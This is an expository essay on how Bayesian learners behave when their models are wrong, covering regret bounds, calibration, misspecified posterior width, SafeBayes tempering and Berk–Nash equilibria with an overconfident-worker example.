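Even when the condition holds, a learner can predict well and believe falsehoods. Shalizi's main example is a source that produces 1s only in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of 0s of any length. The learner considers every process in which the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, for any finite $k$, and no symbol ever has probability zero. All of these processes are false, because knowing whether a block of 1s can end may require looking back further than any fixed $k$. A longer memory always fits a little better, so the posterior keeps shifting towards longer memories and never settles. The learner's average loss per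 symbol still approaches that of a forecaster who knows the source. But the learner never stops believing that a single 1 can appear between two 0s, which the source never produces.

### A guarantee with no assumption about the data

If we assume nothing about how the data are generated, we have no true process to compare the learner with. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook on the subject, therefore compares a forecaster with a class of reference forecasters. For a Bayesian learner, the natural reference class is its own hypotheses. The loss on each flip is the negative log of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome.

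The regret bound of $\log 2$ for the learner with two biases is one case of a general bound, which *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives in a few lines. Write $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ for the hypotheses, $w_1,w_2,\dots$ for their prior weights and $\xi(x)$ for the learner's probability for a whole sequence $x$:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(x)\;\ge\; w_k\,\rho_k(x)$$

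$$-\log\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log\rho_k(x)+\log\frac1{w_k}$$

The left side is the learner's total loss. It exceeds the total loss of hypothesis $k$ by at most the log of one over that hypothesis's prior weight, for every sequence of any length. The bound therefore holds even if an adversary who knows the learner's prior chooses each flip to increase the learner's loss.

A uniform prior over biases needs a separate argument, because it gives each exact bias a weight of zero and the bound above becomes infinite. The argument appears in a set of lecture notes, Joseph (2014), in *Lecture 6*. The learner's probability for a particular sequence with $r$ heads in $n$ flips is

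$$\int_0^1 q^r(1-q)^{n-r}\,dq=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nr}.$$

The best fixed bias in hindsight is $r/n$, which gives the sequence probability $(r/n)^r(1-r/n)^{n-r}$. Dividing this by the learner's probability for the sequence gives $n+1$ times the chance of exactly $r$ heads in $n$ flips of a coin with bias $r/n$. That chance is at most one, so the regret is at most $\ln(n+1)$. The regret reaches this limit only when all the flips come out the same, so an intricate pattern is not the learner's worst case.

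The first 1,023 flips of the doubling sequence include 341 heads. The best fixed bias is one third, which loses about 651 nats. The learner's regret can be at most $\ln 1024$, or 6.9 nats, and here it is 3.3. The table compares its total loss with that of some other forecasters.

| Forecaster | Total loss over 1,023 flips (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 709 |
| Laplace's rule | 654 |
| Best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight | 651 |
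| Laplace's rule, applied separately after heads and after tails | 60 |
| Any Bayesian who gave the true rule a prior of one in a million | at most 14 |
| A forecaster who knows the rule | 0 |

The learner has done nearly as well as possible by the standard of its class. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that no forecaster can guarantee a regret against all fixed biases much below $\tfrac12\ln n+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac\pi2$, which is about 3.7 nats for this length. A better updating rule could therefore improve the learner's guarantee by only about three nats, while a slightly richer class improves its actual loss by almost 600 nats. The learner in the fourth row of the table uses such a class, with separate unknown chances for a head after a head and a head after a tail. It soon learns that flips tend to repeat, and it incurs a large loss only at the start of each new run.

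If two people repeatedly divide their whole fortune among the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecasts, the log of the ratio of their final fortunes equals the difference between their total losses, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show this for a series of horse races. In the coin example, someone betting according to the best fixed bias would finish with about 27 times the learner's money, and someone who knew the rule would finish with about $10^{284}$ times as much.

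The regret bound therefore limits only how much worse the learner predicts than its own best hypothesis. If every hypothesis predicts badly, a learner with low regret predicts badly too. The bound holds throughout the sequence, but an observer can't use it to infer what the learner believes. After 1,023 flips, the learner is sure of a bias near one third and is ahead of a constant 50% forecast by about 55 nats. Over the next 341 flips, all of them heads, it loses this lead and falls about 3 nats behind. At flip 1,364, it is sure of a bias near one half.

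One response is to make the class as large as possible. The Solomonoff prior is the theoretical limit of this approach, giving some weight to every computable predictor, including one that uses the doubling rule. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a learner with this prior has bounded regret against any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. But no computer can calculate the prior exactly, and without realizability the learner's posterior can still oscillate forever.

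### Calibration

An observer might ask only for the weaker guarantee that the learner's forecasts are calibrated. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. The theorem applies to any infinite series of days, not just days grouped by forecast value, as long as the decision to include a day uses only information available the day before. The forecaster assigns probability one to the share of those days on which the event happens coming to match the average forecast for them.

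Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the gap between each outcome and its forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened before. The proof divides the gap on the first selected day by one, the gap on the second by two, and so on. The running total of these terms is a martingale with bounded variance, so it converges, and a standard lemma then shows that the plain average of the gaps goes to zero. As in Doob's theorem, "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's law, not the true one.

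Dawid discusses this learner, with its uniform prior over biases. If the share of heads converges to any limit, the forecasts converge to the same limit, and the learner is calibrated in the ordinary sense even when its model is false. Only a "pathological" source would prevent this, and the doubling sequence is one. In its first 1,023 flips, the learner's forecast was between 45% and 55% for 281 flips, of which 94 (33%) were heads. By flip 2,047, 370 of 557 such flips (66%) were heads. This share keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so the learner never becomes calibrated.

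The learner's forecasts for a strictly alternating sequence pass this test, but they fail a slightly harder one that Dawid suggests, which checks only the flips right after a head. The learner gives each of these flips a 50% chance of heads, but all of them are tails.

The learner gave probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, so no tally of past forecasts can persuade it that it is. If it adjusts its forecasts to fit the tally, it no longer follows its own prior. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would statistical software, and revise or replace them when they clearly conflict with the facts, even though this breaks the rules of Bayesian coherence. Joseph Kadane objected, in a comment printed with the paper, that no finite run of data determines what happens in the limit, and that the forecaster's prior already specifies a response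 to every possible run. His objection is fair as a point about coherence, but an observer watching the doubling sequence would still be foolish to wait for the limit before doubting the model.

Oakes (1985) showed that no prior makes a forecaster calibrated on every sequence. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes a simple adversary that defeats any forecaster whose forecasts it can predict. The adversary produces a head whenever the forecast for heads is below 50%, and a tail otherwise. Against Laplace's rule, the result is strict alternation, with a forecast of exactly 50% before every tail and slightly below 50% before every head. Grouping the 50% forecasts separately from the lower ones reveals the error, which wider groups hide.

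*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring them as close as it likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence, even against the adversary. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) points out that the procedure can be very simple. In one version, the forecaster announces only whole percentages and records whether each has had too many heads or too few. There can't have been too few heads at 0% or too many at 100%. So unless some percentage has a perfect record, there must be two neighbouring percentages where the lower has had too many heads and the higher too few. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. A head makes the lower one's record worse and the higher one's better, and a tail does the reverse. With the right odds, the expected effects nearly cancel whichever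 comes next.

The sequence must not depend on the random choice. Belot notes that an adversary who hears each forecast before choosing the outcome still wins. Vovk and Shafer showed that when the condition holds, random forecasts can do even better, passing any statistical test that takes the form of a betting strategy.

The forecaster in this procedure knows nothing about the sequence and learns nothing about it beyond its own record. Its success shows how little calibration demands. Foster and Hart make the missing part precise with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). It is the sum of two parts:

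$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration score}+\text{refinement score}$$

The calibration score measures how far each announced probability is from the actual frequency on the days when the forecaster announced it. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 50% has a perfect calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern, and announces 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry day, is miscalibrated, with a calibration score of 0.0625, but has a perfect refinement score of 0.

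An observer can correct the second forecaster's mistake by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. Forecasts of 75% soon become 100%, and forecasts of 25% become 0%. Foster and Hart prove that, on any sequence, this substitution lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the original calibration score. The correction doesn't help the forecaster who always announces 50%, because it has already rained on half of those days.

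## A regression learner with the wrong noise model

A learner that is wrong only about the noise in its data can still learn the quantity it wants to know. Suppose it estimates a length from repeated measurements whose errors are normally distributed with variance 4, but it assumes the variance is 1. If its prior is nearly flat, then after $n$ measurements its posterior is a normal distribution centred on the average measurement, with variance $1/n$. The average converges to the true length, so the learner's beliefs concentrate there too.

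The learner's 95% interval is too narrow. It extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ on either side of the average, but the average has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt n$, so the interval contains the true length in only about 67% of data sets. More data shrink the interval and the typical error in the same proportion, so the figure is the same after a hundred measurements as after a million. If the true variance were 100 instead of 4, the figure would be 16%, and if it were ¼, it would be 99.99%. The example is adapted from *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012), which points out that the share can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

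### The width of the posterior

A 95% credible interval is one that the learner believes contains the true value with 95% posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of data sets. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies when the model is correct, smooth and described by a fixed number of parameters. After many observations, the posterior is then close to a bell curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and its width matches how much that estimate varies between data sets. Credible intervals are therefore also confidence intervals.

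Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for wrong models. The posterior $\Pi_n$ is still close to a bell curve around the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_n$:

$$\Pi_n\;\approx\;N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\;\tfrac1n V^{-1}\right)$$

The estimate converges to the best fit $\theta^*$, as in the results of Berk and White, and $V$ is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the KL divergence at $\theta^*$. The theorem assumes that the best fit is unique, that the log-likelihood is smooth near it, that the prior density is continuous and positive there, and that the posterior already shrinks towards it at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. But the covariance of the estimate itself, over repeated data sets, is

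$$\tfrac1n\,V^{-1}S\,V^{-1},\qquad S=E_Q\!\left[\dot\ell\,\dot\ell^{\,T}\right].$$

Here $\dot\ell$ is the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood at the best fit, and the expectation is under the true distribution $Q$. Statisticians call $V^{-1} S V^{-1}$ the sandwich covariance because $S$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$.

$V$ determines how sharply the log-likelihood curves near its peak, and Bayes' rule turns that curvature into the width of the posterior. $S$ determines how much the slope there varies between data sets, and hence how far the peak moves. When the model is correct, $V=S$ and the sandwich reduces to $V^{-1}$. For the measurements above, $V=1$ and $S=4$. One of White's tests for misspecification is based on estimating both from the data and comparing them.

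The mismatch arises because the learner misjudges how accurate its estimate is, not because the estimate is poor. Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that the sandwich covariance is the lowest variance an unbiased estimator of the best fit can have when the true process is unknown. The learner's estimate reaches that limit for large samples.

A learner that estimated the noise variance instead of assuming it would soon find the value 4 and report a correct interval, but this does not work when the noise is uneven. In regression, a learner predicts a number $Y$ from one or more inputs, and the standard model assumes the noise in $Y$ has the same variance at every input. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, designed a simple process that breaks this assumption. They toss a fair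 coin for each data point. On heads, the input $X$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $Y$ is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 0.05. On tails, $X$ and $Y$ are both exactly 0.

The true relation is a flat line at zero, and half of the points lie exactly on it, at the origin. Suppose a learner fits a straight line with an unknown noise variance. Its best fit is the flat line with a noise variance of 0.025, the average over both kinds of point. Its 95% interval for the intercept is correct. For the slope, the posterior variance is about $0.15/n$, but the actual variance of the estimate is $0.30/n$, so the interval contains the true slope only 83% of the time. The interval is too narrow because the points at the origin carry no information about the slope, yet they reduce the estimated noise variance to half that of the other points.

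### Overfitting with a flat line available

In a straight-line model, the wrong noise assumption only makes the learner misstate its precision. Grünwald and van Ommen gave the learner a richer class of models, polynomials of every degree up to 50. The prior favoured simplicity and put more than half of its probability on the degree-zero model, which contains the best fit. The learner predicted by averaging over all the polynomials, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Such averaging normally protects against overfitting, which means fitting noise as if it were a pattern.

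After 100 points, about 50 of them at zero, the learner's predicted curve swung well away from the flat line. It overfitted less than ordinary least squares would have, but still enough to predict very badly. When the researchers removed the points at zero, the same learner did well on those that remained. So the points at zero had caused the failure, even though they lay exactly on the line the learner was meant to find. Grünwald and van Ommen call them "in-liers", in contrast to outliers, which are a familiar danger in regression.

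Their main experiment used up to 50 independent inputs, of which only the first four affected $Y$. As before, half the data points had all values equal to zero. Averaged over 30 runs, the learner gave most of its posterior probability to models with far too many inputs, and it also expected its errors to be smaller than they were. Until the learner had seen about 100 data points, its average squared prediction error was about three times that of the best fit. It then recovered, though this took longer with 100 possible inputs. When the noise was even, the learner did very well, and doubling the number of inputs made almost no difference.

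The result does not depend on one choice of prior. A uniform prior over the number of inputs gave indistinguishable results, and making the easy points nearly zero instead of exactly zero reduced the effect without removing it. One standard prior worked well until the researchers raised the share of easy points. Several non-Bayesian model selection methods, including some forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose the design to be "evil", and that anyone who plotted the data would pick a better model. They leave for further work whether ordinary data often cause the same trouble less visibly.

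### A mixture better than its parts

The low-regret guarantee from the last section applies to this learner, so its total log loss cannot be much higher than the best fit's. Any single hypothesis in this class with near-best log loss also has near-best squared error. The learner, however, had high squared error despite its low log loss.

This is possible because the learner predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, and a mixture can be unlike any hypothesis in the class. In a simplified calculation, many wiggly curves all pass through zero at $X=0$ and spread out elsewhere, where their heights vary around the flat line with variance 0.045. Each curve has a noise variance of 0.005. At $X=0$ the curves agree, so the mixture predicts a value very near zero. Elsewhere the variance between curves adds to the noise variance for a total of 0.05, which is exactly the true variance there. The table gives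 the average log loss per data point, which can be negative because it uses probability densities.

| Forecaster | At zero | Elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit (flat line, variance 0.025) | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| A single wiggly curve (variance 0.005) | −1.73 | 7.77 | 3.02 |
| Mixture of wiggly curves | −1.73 | −0.08 | −0.90 |

Every hypothesis in the mixture predicts very badly, but the mixture beats the best fit by almost half a nat per point. None of the learner's hypotheses has uneven noise, but its uncertainty about the curve has the same effect on its predictions. In this simplified version the average curve is still flat. In the polynomial experiment it was wrong away from zero, but the gain at zero outweighed the loss from that error.

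The underlying problem is that the class is not convex, so mixtures of its members can lie outside it. If no mixture could predict better than the best single member, Grünwald and van Ommen would call the misspecification benign and expect little trouble. The size of the class also matters. The coin learner could not maintain its helpful mixture of 0.3 and 0.6, but a regression with many inputs has enough similar hypotheses to maintain a good mixture for a long time.

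The learner's success at log loss is a warning sign of misspecification. Under its own prior, the chance that its mixture's log loss is at least $K$ nats lower than that of the hypothesis that generated the data is at most $e^{-K}$. After about 90 data points in one run, the mixture led the best fit by more than 30 nats, an event the learner should have given a probability below one in ten trillion. Its regret was negative, which is better than the guarantee required, even though its beliefs favored the wrong hypotheses.

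An observer who does not know the best fit can use a related check, which compares the mixture's loss at each data point with the average loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. The difference is small when the hypotheses with substantial posterior probability make similar predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, under some conditions, the learner is nearly certain in advance that the running total of these differences will grow very slowly, so fast growth indicates that something is wrong with the model. They apply the check to a learner that considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and watches a fair coin. Like the earlier learner with 0.25 and 0.75, it swings between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other. The total jumps every time heads and tails draw level, which should happen roughly $\sqrt n$ times in $n$ flips. An observer can therefore detect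 the problem from the record of past posteriors even when the current posterior shows no sign of it.

### A failure that lasts forever

With any finite number of input variables, the regression learner eventually recovers. The experiments suggest that with infinitely many it never would, but Grünwald and van Ommen could not run that case and did not prove it. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, by Grünwald and Langford, proves that a learner never recovers in a different problem. That learner sorts cases into two categories and chooses among infinitely many classifiers, each of which takes its answer directly from its own feature of the case. The learner assumes that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every case, so it too wrongly assumes even noise.

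One classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose each of the others is wrong 35% of the time. They are always right on the easy 30% of inputs. On the remaining 70%, each is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the others.

After $m$ examples, about $0.7m$ have been hard. A given bad classifier gets all of these right with probability about $2^{-0.7m}$, so among somewhat more than $2^{0.7m}$ bad classifiers, there is very likely one that has made no errors. If the prior falls off slowly, giving the $k$th classifier a probability of roughly $1/k$, this error-free classifier has a prior probability of about $2^{-0.7m}$. The good classifier has a fixed prior probability, but its errors on 20% of the examples reduce its likelihood to about $2^{-0.72m}$. The error-free classifier therefore has the higher posterior probability, by a factor that grows exponentially with $m$.

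More data do not help, because although any particular lucky classifier will eventually make mistakes, by then the learner can find another with a perfect record. Grünwald and Langford prove that, with probability approaching one as the data accumulate, the learner's error rate stays at about 35% or higher when its list includes a classifier with an error rate of 20%. By the same reasoning, the learner favors the bad classifiers whenever their error rate is below $H(\mu)/2$, where $\mu$ is the error rate of the good one and $H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$. The bad classifiers' error rate can therefore exceed the good one's by as much as 16 percentage points.

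Grünwald and Langford also show that the learner's average error rate over a long run cannot exceed $H(\mu)$. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, that ceiling is about 29%, and the learner in their construction reaches about 14%. The data contain enough information to do better, since a simple non-Bayesian method that picks the classifier with the lowest guaranteed bound on its error converges to the best error rate for any prior that gives every classifier positive probability.

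The best fit is unique for this learner, and the prior gives it positive probability. A reader of Berk's theorem might think this condition the most important, but the learner lacks any limit on how many rivals can fit the data well by chance.

### What restores concentration

Luck plays a role even when a learner considers only the biases 0.3 and 0.6 for a fair coin. Under a correct model, the likelihood ratio of a rival to the best fit has an expected value of exactly one. Here, the ratio of 0.3 to 0.6 is multiplied by 0.5 after a head and by 1.75 after a tail, so its expected value grows by a factor of 1.125 per flip. After 100 flips, the expected ratio is about 130,000, although the typical ratio is 1/800, because rare runs with many tails raise the average. These runs hardly matter with one rival, but with a huge number of rivals, each depending on different accidents of the data, there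 is always some rival that a rare run favors.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 conditions for very rich classes deal with this directly. They use the likelihood ratio raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of extremely lucky outcomes. For the coin, with $\alpha=0.2$, the expected value of this quantity per flip is 0.9945. Since this is below one, the chance that 0.3 has a higher likelihood than 0.6 after $n$ flips is at most $0.9945^n$.

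The theorem has two main requirements for the posterior to shrink to within a distance $\varepsilon_n$ of the best fit after $n$ observations.

- The prior must give the hypotheses that fit almost as well as the best one a probability of at least $e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$, for some constant $L$.
- It must be possible to cover the rivals between distance $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ from the best fit with at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ convex sets, for every $\varepsilon$ above $\varepsilon_n$. For every distribution in each set, some power of the likelihood ratio must have an expected value of at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2/4}$.

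The second requirement ensures that the chance of a set of rivals beating the best fit by luck falls faster than the number of sets grows. The sets have to be convex because the posterior mixes the hypotheses in each set, and these mixtures must also fit worse than the best fit, even if they are not in the learner's class. When the class itself is convex, it is enough to use an ordinary count of the small balls needed to cover it.

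Ramamoorthi and colleagues give a short proof of the central step. Take a convex set of hypotheses whose KL divergences all exceed the smallest by at least a fixed margin. The learner's average forecast over the set always stays in the set, so it is expected to predict the next observation worse than the best fit does. These shortfalls accumulate, and the set's posterior probability goes to zero as long as the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the best fit. The hypotheses far from the best fit rarely form one convex set, so a modest number of such sets must cover them. In one version, the number of sets may grow only as a power of $n$, and any hypotheses left over must have an exponentially small total prior probability. For classes that are not convex, they instead require the likelihood ratios to vary continuously, and again limit either the size of the class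 or the spread of the prior.

These results explain the pattern in the regression experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen note that, with finitely many inputs, a finite cover exists and a theorem of this type guarantees recovery, though it may come very late. With infinitely many inputs there is no finite cover, so the guarantee no longer applies. However, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that even in a rich class, a learner that assumes normal errors can still find the true regression function when the errors are not normal.

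A learner with two coins in its class can easily make the class convex by adding all the biases in between. A regression learner would have to allow the noise at each input to be any mixture of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

### Giving the data less weight

A cheaper repair keeps the class and changes the update rule. The learner raises the likelihood to a power $w$ before multiplying it by the prior:

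$$\pi_w(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^w$$

With $w=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $w=0$ the learner never updates its beliefs. Values in between give a tempered posterior. In the measurement example, $w=\tfrac14$ widens the posterior variance from $1/n$ to $4/n$ and restores the 95% interval's proper coverage.

A low enough weight also removes the advantage of lucky rivals. Bochkina describes the condition for this, which is that the likelihood ratio of each rival to the best fit, raised to the power $w$, must have an expected value of at most one. For the fair coin and the biases 0.3 and 0.6, any weight up to about 0.34 meets this condition. However, a lower weight slows learning. At a weight of one third, the learner would typically need 300 flips instead of 100 to reach odds of 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6.

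The right weight depends on the true process, which the learner does not know. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses it from the data. In the main regression experiment, it tries weights from 1 down to 1/256. For each weight, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior before each point, and records the average log loss on that point of a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. It then selects the weight with the lowest total loss. Selecting the weight by the mixture's log loss, as a Bayesian naturally would, leads to a weight near 1, because the mixture predicts well when the individual hypotheses predict badly.

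SafeBayes usually chose a weight near 0.4 in this experiment. It needed about twice as many data points with uneven noise as with even noise to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment and better in another.

The proven guarantee for SafeBayes does not cover the regression experiments in which it did so well. Grünwald showed in 2012 that SafeBayes concentrates on the best fit if the prior gives enough probability to its neighbourhood and the likelihood ratios between hypotheses have a common upper limit. The guarantee applies to the average of all posteriors so far, not to the current posterior alone. Normal noise violates the limit on likelihood ratios, but Grünwald and van Ommen expect further work to remove this requirement.

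They also say that SafeBayes is the wrong tool for some purposes. A learner that cares only about log loss, for example because it compresses data, should use ordinary Bayes, whose mixture had lower log loss than the best fit. The weight should be lower only if the learner needs other kinds of good predictions or an accurate idea of its own errors. So an observer must know what the beliefs are for before judging whether the update rule is adequate.

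Other methods choose the weight to correct the width of the posterior. Jewson (2026) surveys several in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, including some that match the posterior to the results of resampling the data and some that aim directly for the right coverage. Jewson also reports a 2025 result by Agnoletto and colleagues that gives tempering a firmer basis in regression. They showed that a learner that specifies only the mean and variance of the data, not the full shape of the noise, arrives at a tempered posterior.

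But Jewson points out that one weight cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. For the straight-line learner, a weight of one half would raise the coverage of the interval for the slope from 83% to the proper 95%. But it would also widen the interval for the height at zero, whose coverage was already correct, until it covered the true value 99.4% of the time. Jewson describes two methods that match the sandwich covariance for all parameters at once. One adjusts the curvature of the log-likelihood, and the other replaces the log-likelihood with a function of its gradient. Even these give correct intervals only for the best fit. If the true relation were a curve, the learner could have a calibrated interval for the slope of the best straight line and still badly mispredict $Y$ at most inputs.

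## An overconfident worker who settles on a wrong belief

The coin and regression learners observed data that their beliefs could not affect, so the best-fit set stayed fixed while they learned. A worker who decides how hard to work does affect the data, because output depends on effort and effort depends on what the worker believes. The data are therefore action-dependent, and the hypothesis that fits them best can change when the worker's behaviour changes.

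Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a worker who is also overconfident. In each period the worker chooses an effort level $a$ and then sees output:

$$Y=(\text{ability}+a)\times\text{return}+\text{noise}$$

The noise is normal with variance 1. Effort costs $a^2/2$, and the worker tries to maximize output minus this cost. Suppose true ability and the true return are both 1. The worker learns about the return by Bayes' rule but stays certain that ability is 2, whatever the data. Heidhues and colleagues consider this realistic because people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also study a variant in which the learner starts out unsure of their ability but always overrates their own contribution, and the learner reaches the same false belief about the outside world.

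If the worker expects a return of $\theta$, an extra unit of effort brings in $\theta$ and costs $a$, so the best effort is $a=\theta$. The right effort is therefore 1. Now suppose the worker holds effort at some level $a$ for a long time. Output averages $1+a$, but the worker's model says it should average $(2+a)\theta$. Only one return reconciles the two:

$$\theta(a)=\frac{1+a}{2+a}$$

This is always below 1. The worker can't attribute disappointing output to ability, so the return takes the blame.

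Suppose the worker starts with the correct belief that the return is 1. The table shows what happens if the worker keeps each effort level long enough to learn all they can from it, and then adjusts.

| Effort | Output the worker expects | Actual average output | Return the worker infers | Average output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.500 |
| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 1.444 |
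| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 | 1.430 |
| 0.619 | 1.621 | 1.619 | 0.618 | 1.427 |

The process stops where the inferred return equals the effort. This requires $a=(1+a)/(2+a)$, or $a^2+a=1$, so effort and the believed return are both about 0.618.

If a contract had fixed effort at 1, the worker's belief would have stopped at 0.667, so being free to act on what they learn leaves the worker more wrong and worse off. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating and prove that it happens whenever the best action rises with the unknown quantity and does not rise with ability. If an underconfident worker thinks their ability is 0.5, fixed effort of 1 leads them to infer a return of 1.333, but adjusting effort brings the belief down to 1.281, which is closer to the truth.

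The damage can be much greater in other settings. Suppose a policymaker tries to match a policy to underlying conditions, and each unit of mismatch lowers the country's performance by $k$ units, where $k<1$. (The original loss function is smooth; this is a simplification.) Performance also rises one for one with the policymaker's competence and with how good conditions are. A policymaker who overrates their own competence by one unit ends up too pessimistic about conditions by $1/(1-k)$ units. With $k=0.5$ the error is 2 units, and with $k=0.9$ it is 10. The more a mismatch hurts performance, the further off the policy ends up, because each wrong adjustment worsens results and the policymaker blames conditions for them. Underrating competence by one unit leads to an error of only $1/(1+k)$, which is never more than 1.

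Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In a laboratory experiment, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, found that overconfident subjects repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs. FernUni's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* reports a large experiment closer to the worker's case, set in a simulated labour market. Overconfident participants blamed poor early results on low returns to effort, and then worked less.

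### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The worker's resting point is an example of a general concept. Write $K(\theta,a)$ for the KL divergence of hypothesis $\theta$ from the truth when the learner takes action $a$. For the worker it is half the squared gap between predicted and actual average output:

$$K(\theta,a)=\tfrac12\bigl[(2+a)\theta-(1+a)\bigr]^2$$

If the learner takes different actions with long-run frequencies $\sigma$, the best-fit set for $\sigma$ contains the hypotheses with the lowest average divergence, weighted by those frequencies:

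$$\Theta(\sigma)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_a \sigma(a)\,K(\theta,a)$$

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium as a pattern of behaviour $\sigma$ for which some belief satisfies two conditions:

- Every action that $\sigma$ uses is optimal under the belief.
- The belief gives probability one to $\Theta(\sigma)$.

The second condition requires only that the belief fit the data produced by the learner's own behaviour as well as the learner's hypotheses allow, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the belief must be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, although the learner may have to alternate between actions.

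If a learner's actions converge, they converge to such an equilibrium. To see why, suppose they converge to $a^*$. In each period, the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and a hypothesis $\theta$ has expected value $K(\theta,a_t)$, given the action taken. The gaps between the ratios and their expected values average out to zero in the long run, even though each action depends on earlier data, because their running total is a martingale under the true law (unlike the posterior in Doob's theorem). Since $a_t$ approaches $a^*$, the average log-likelihood ratio approaches $K(\theta,a^*)$, just as if the learner had always chosen $a^*$.

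From there the proof follows Berk's. Under similar conditions on the hypotheses and the prior, the posterior concentrates on the best-fit set for $a^*$. Each action was optimal under the posterior at the time, and a small change in belief can't make a clearly inferior action optimal. So $a^*$ must be optimal under some belief on its own best-fit set, as the definition requires.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that actions converge, and some learners never settle. Heidhues and colleagues prove convergence for problems like the worker's by narrowing down what the learner can believe in the long run. Whatever effort the worker chooses, the best-fitting return lies between 0.5 and 1, so the worker eventually rules out returns outside this range. Effort then stays between 0.5 and 1 too, and for those efforts the best fit lies between 0.6 and 0.667. Effort between 0.6 and 0.667 implies a best fit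 between 0.615 and 0.625, and repeating this step narrows the range to 0.618. The argument still holds if effort varies along the way, because the best fit to a mixture of effort levels lies between the best fits to each.

Under some regularity conditions, this argument shows that the worker's belief converges with probability one. Someone who knew the worker's true ability, how able the worker thinks they are, and the true return could therefore calculate the worker's eventual effort without seeing any output.

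### An error with no visible misfit

At an effort of 0.618, the worker's model predicts average output of $2.618\times0.618=1.618$. The true average is also $1.618\times1=1.618$. Since the worker is also right about the noise, the whole predicted distribution of output is correct. Forecasts are calibrated, regret is low, and comparing the mixture's loss with that of its members shows nothing unusual. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the worker's beliefs pass a test comparing the noise the worker infers with the true noise, even with infinitely many observations.

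The model is still misspecified, because no single return predicts output correctly at every effort level. The worker believes that output is 1.236 at zero effort and rises by 0.618 per unit of effort, while true output is 1 at zero effort and rises by 1 per unit. The two lines cross at the effort the worker has chosen, which is the only level where the worker collects data.

Random variation in output keeps moving the worker's belief slightly, so effort is never perfectly constant. But the movements shrink so fast that they provide almost no evidence against the worker's belief. Over a million periods, that evidence favours the truth over the worker's belief by only about 0.2 nats on average, or odds of about 1.2 to 1.

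Caring about the future would not make the worker experiment. Heidhues and colleagues prove that a worker who plans ahead converges to the same belief, provided output is linear in the return, as it is here. A worker who is certain of their ability and nearly certain of the return expects to learn almost nothing from an experiment, so they have little reason to try one.

Other Berk–Nash equilibria produce visible errors. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are actually independent, and feedback has no effect. The instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean and expects the second performance to equal the first plus some effect of the feedback. Students who did badly tend to improve after criticism, and students who did well tend to get worse after praise, so the instructor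 concludes that criticism works. If insincere feedback carries a moderate penalty, the instructor may end up praising only students whose first performance is more than one standard deviation above average.

That instructor is right about the average result of criticism but wrong about individual students. The model predicts that a student who performs two standard deviations below average will be 1.7 standard deviations below average next time, when the true expectation is average. Plotting second performances against first ones would reveal the error, but the worker can't make a comparable plot.

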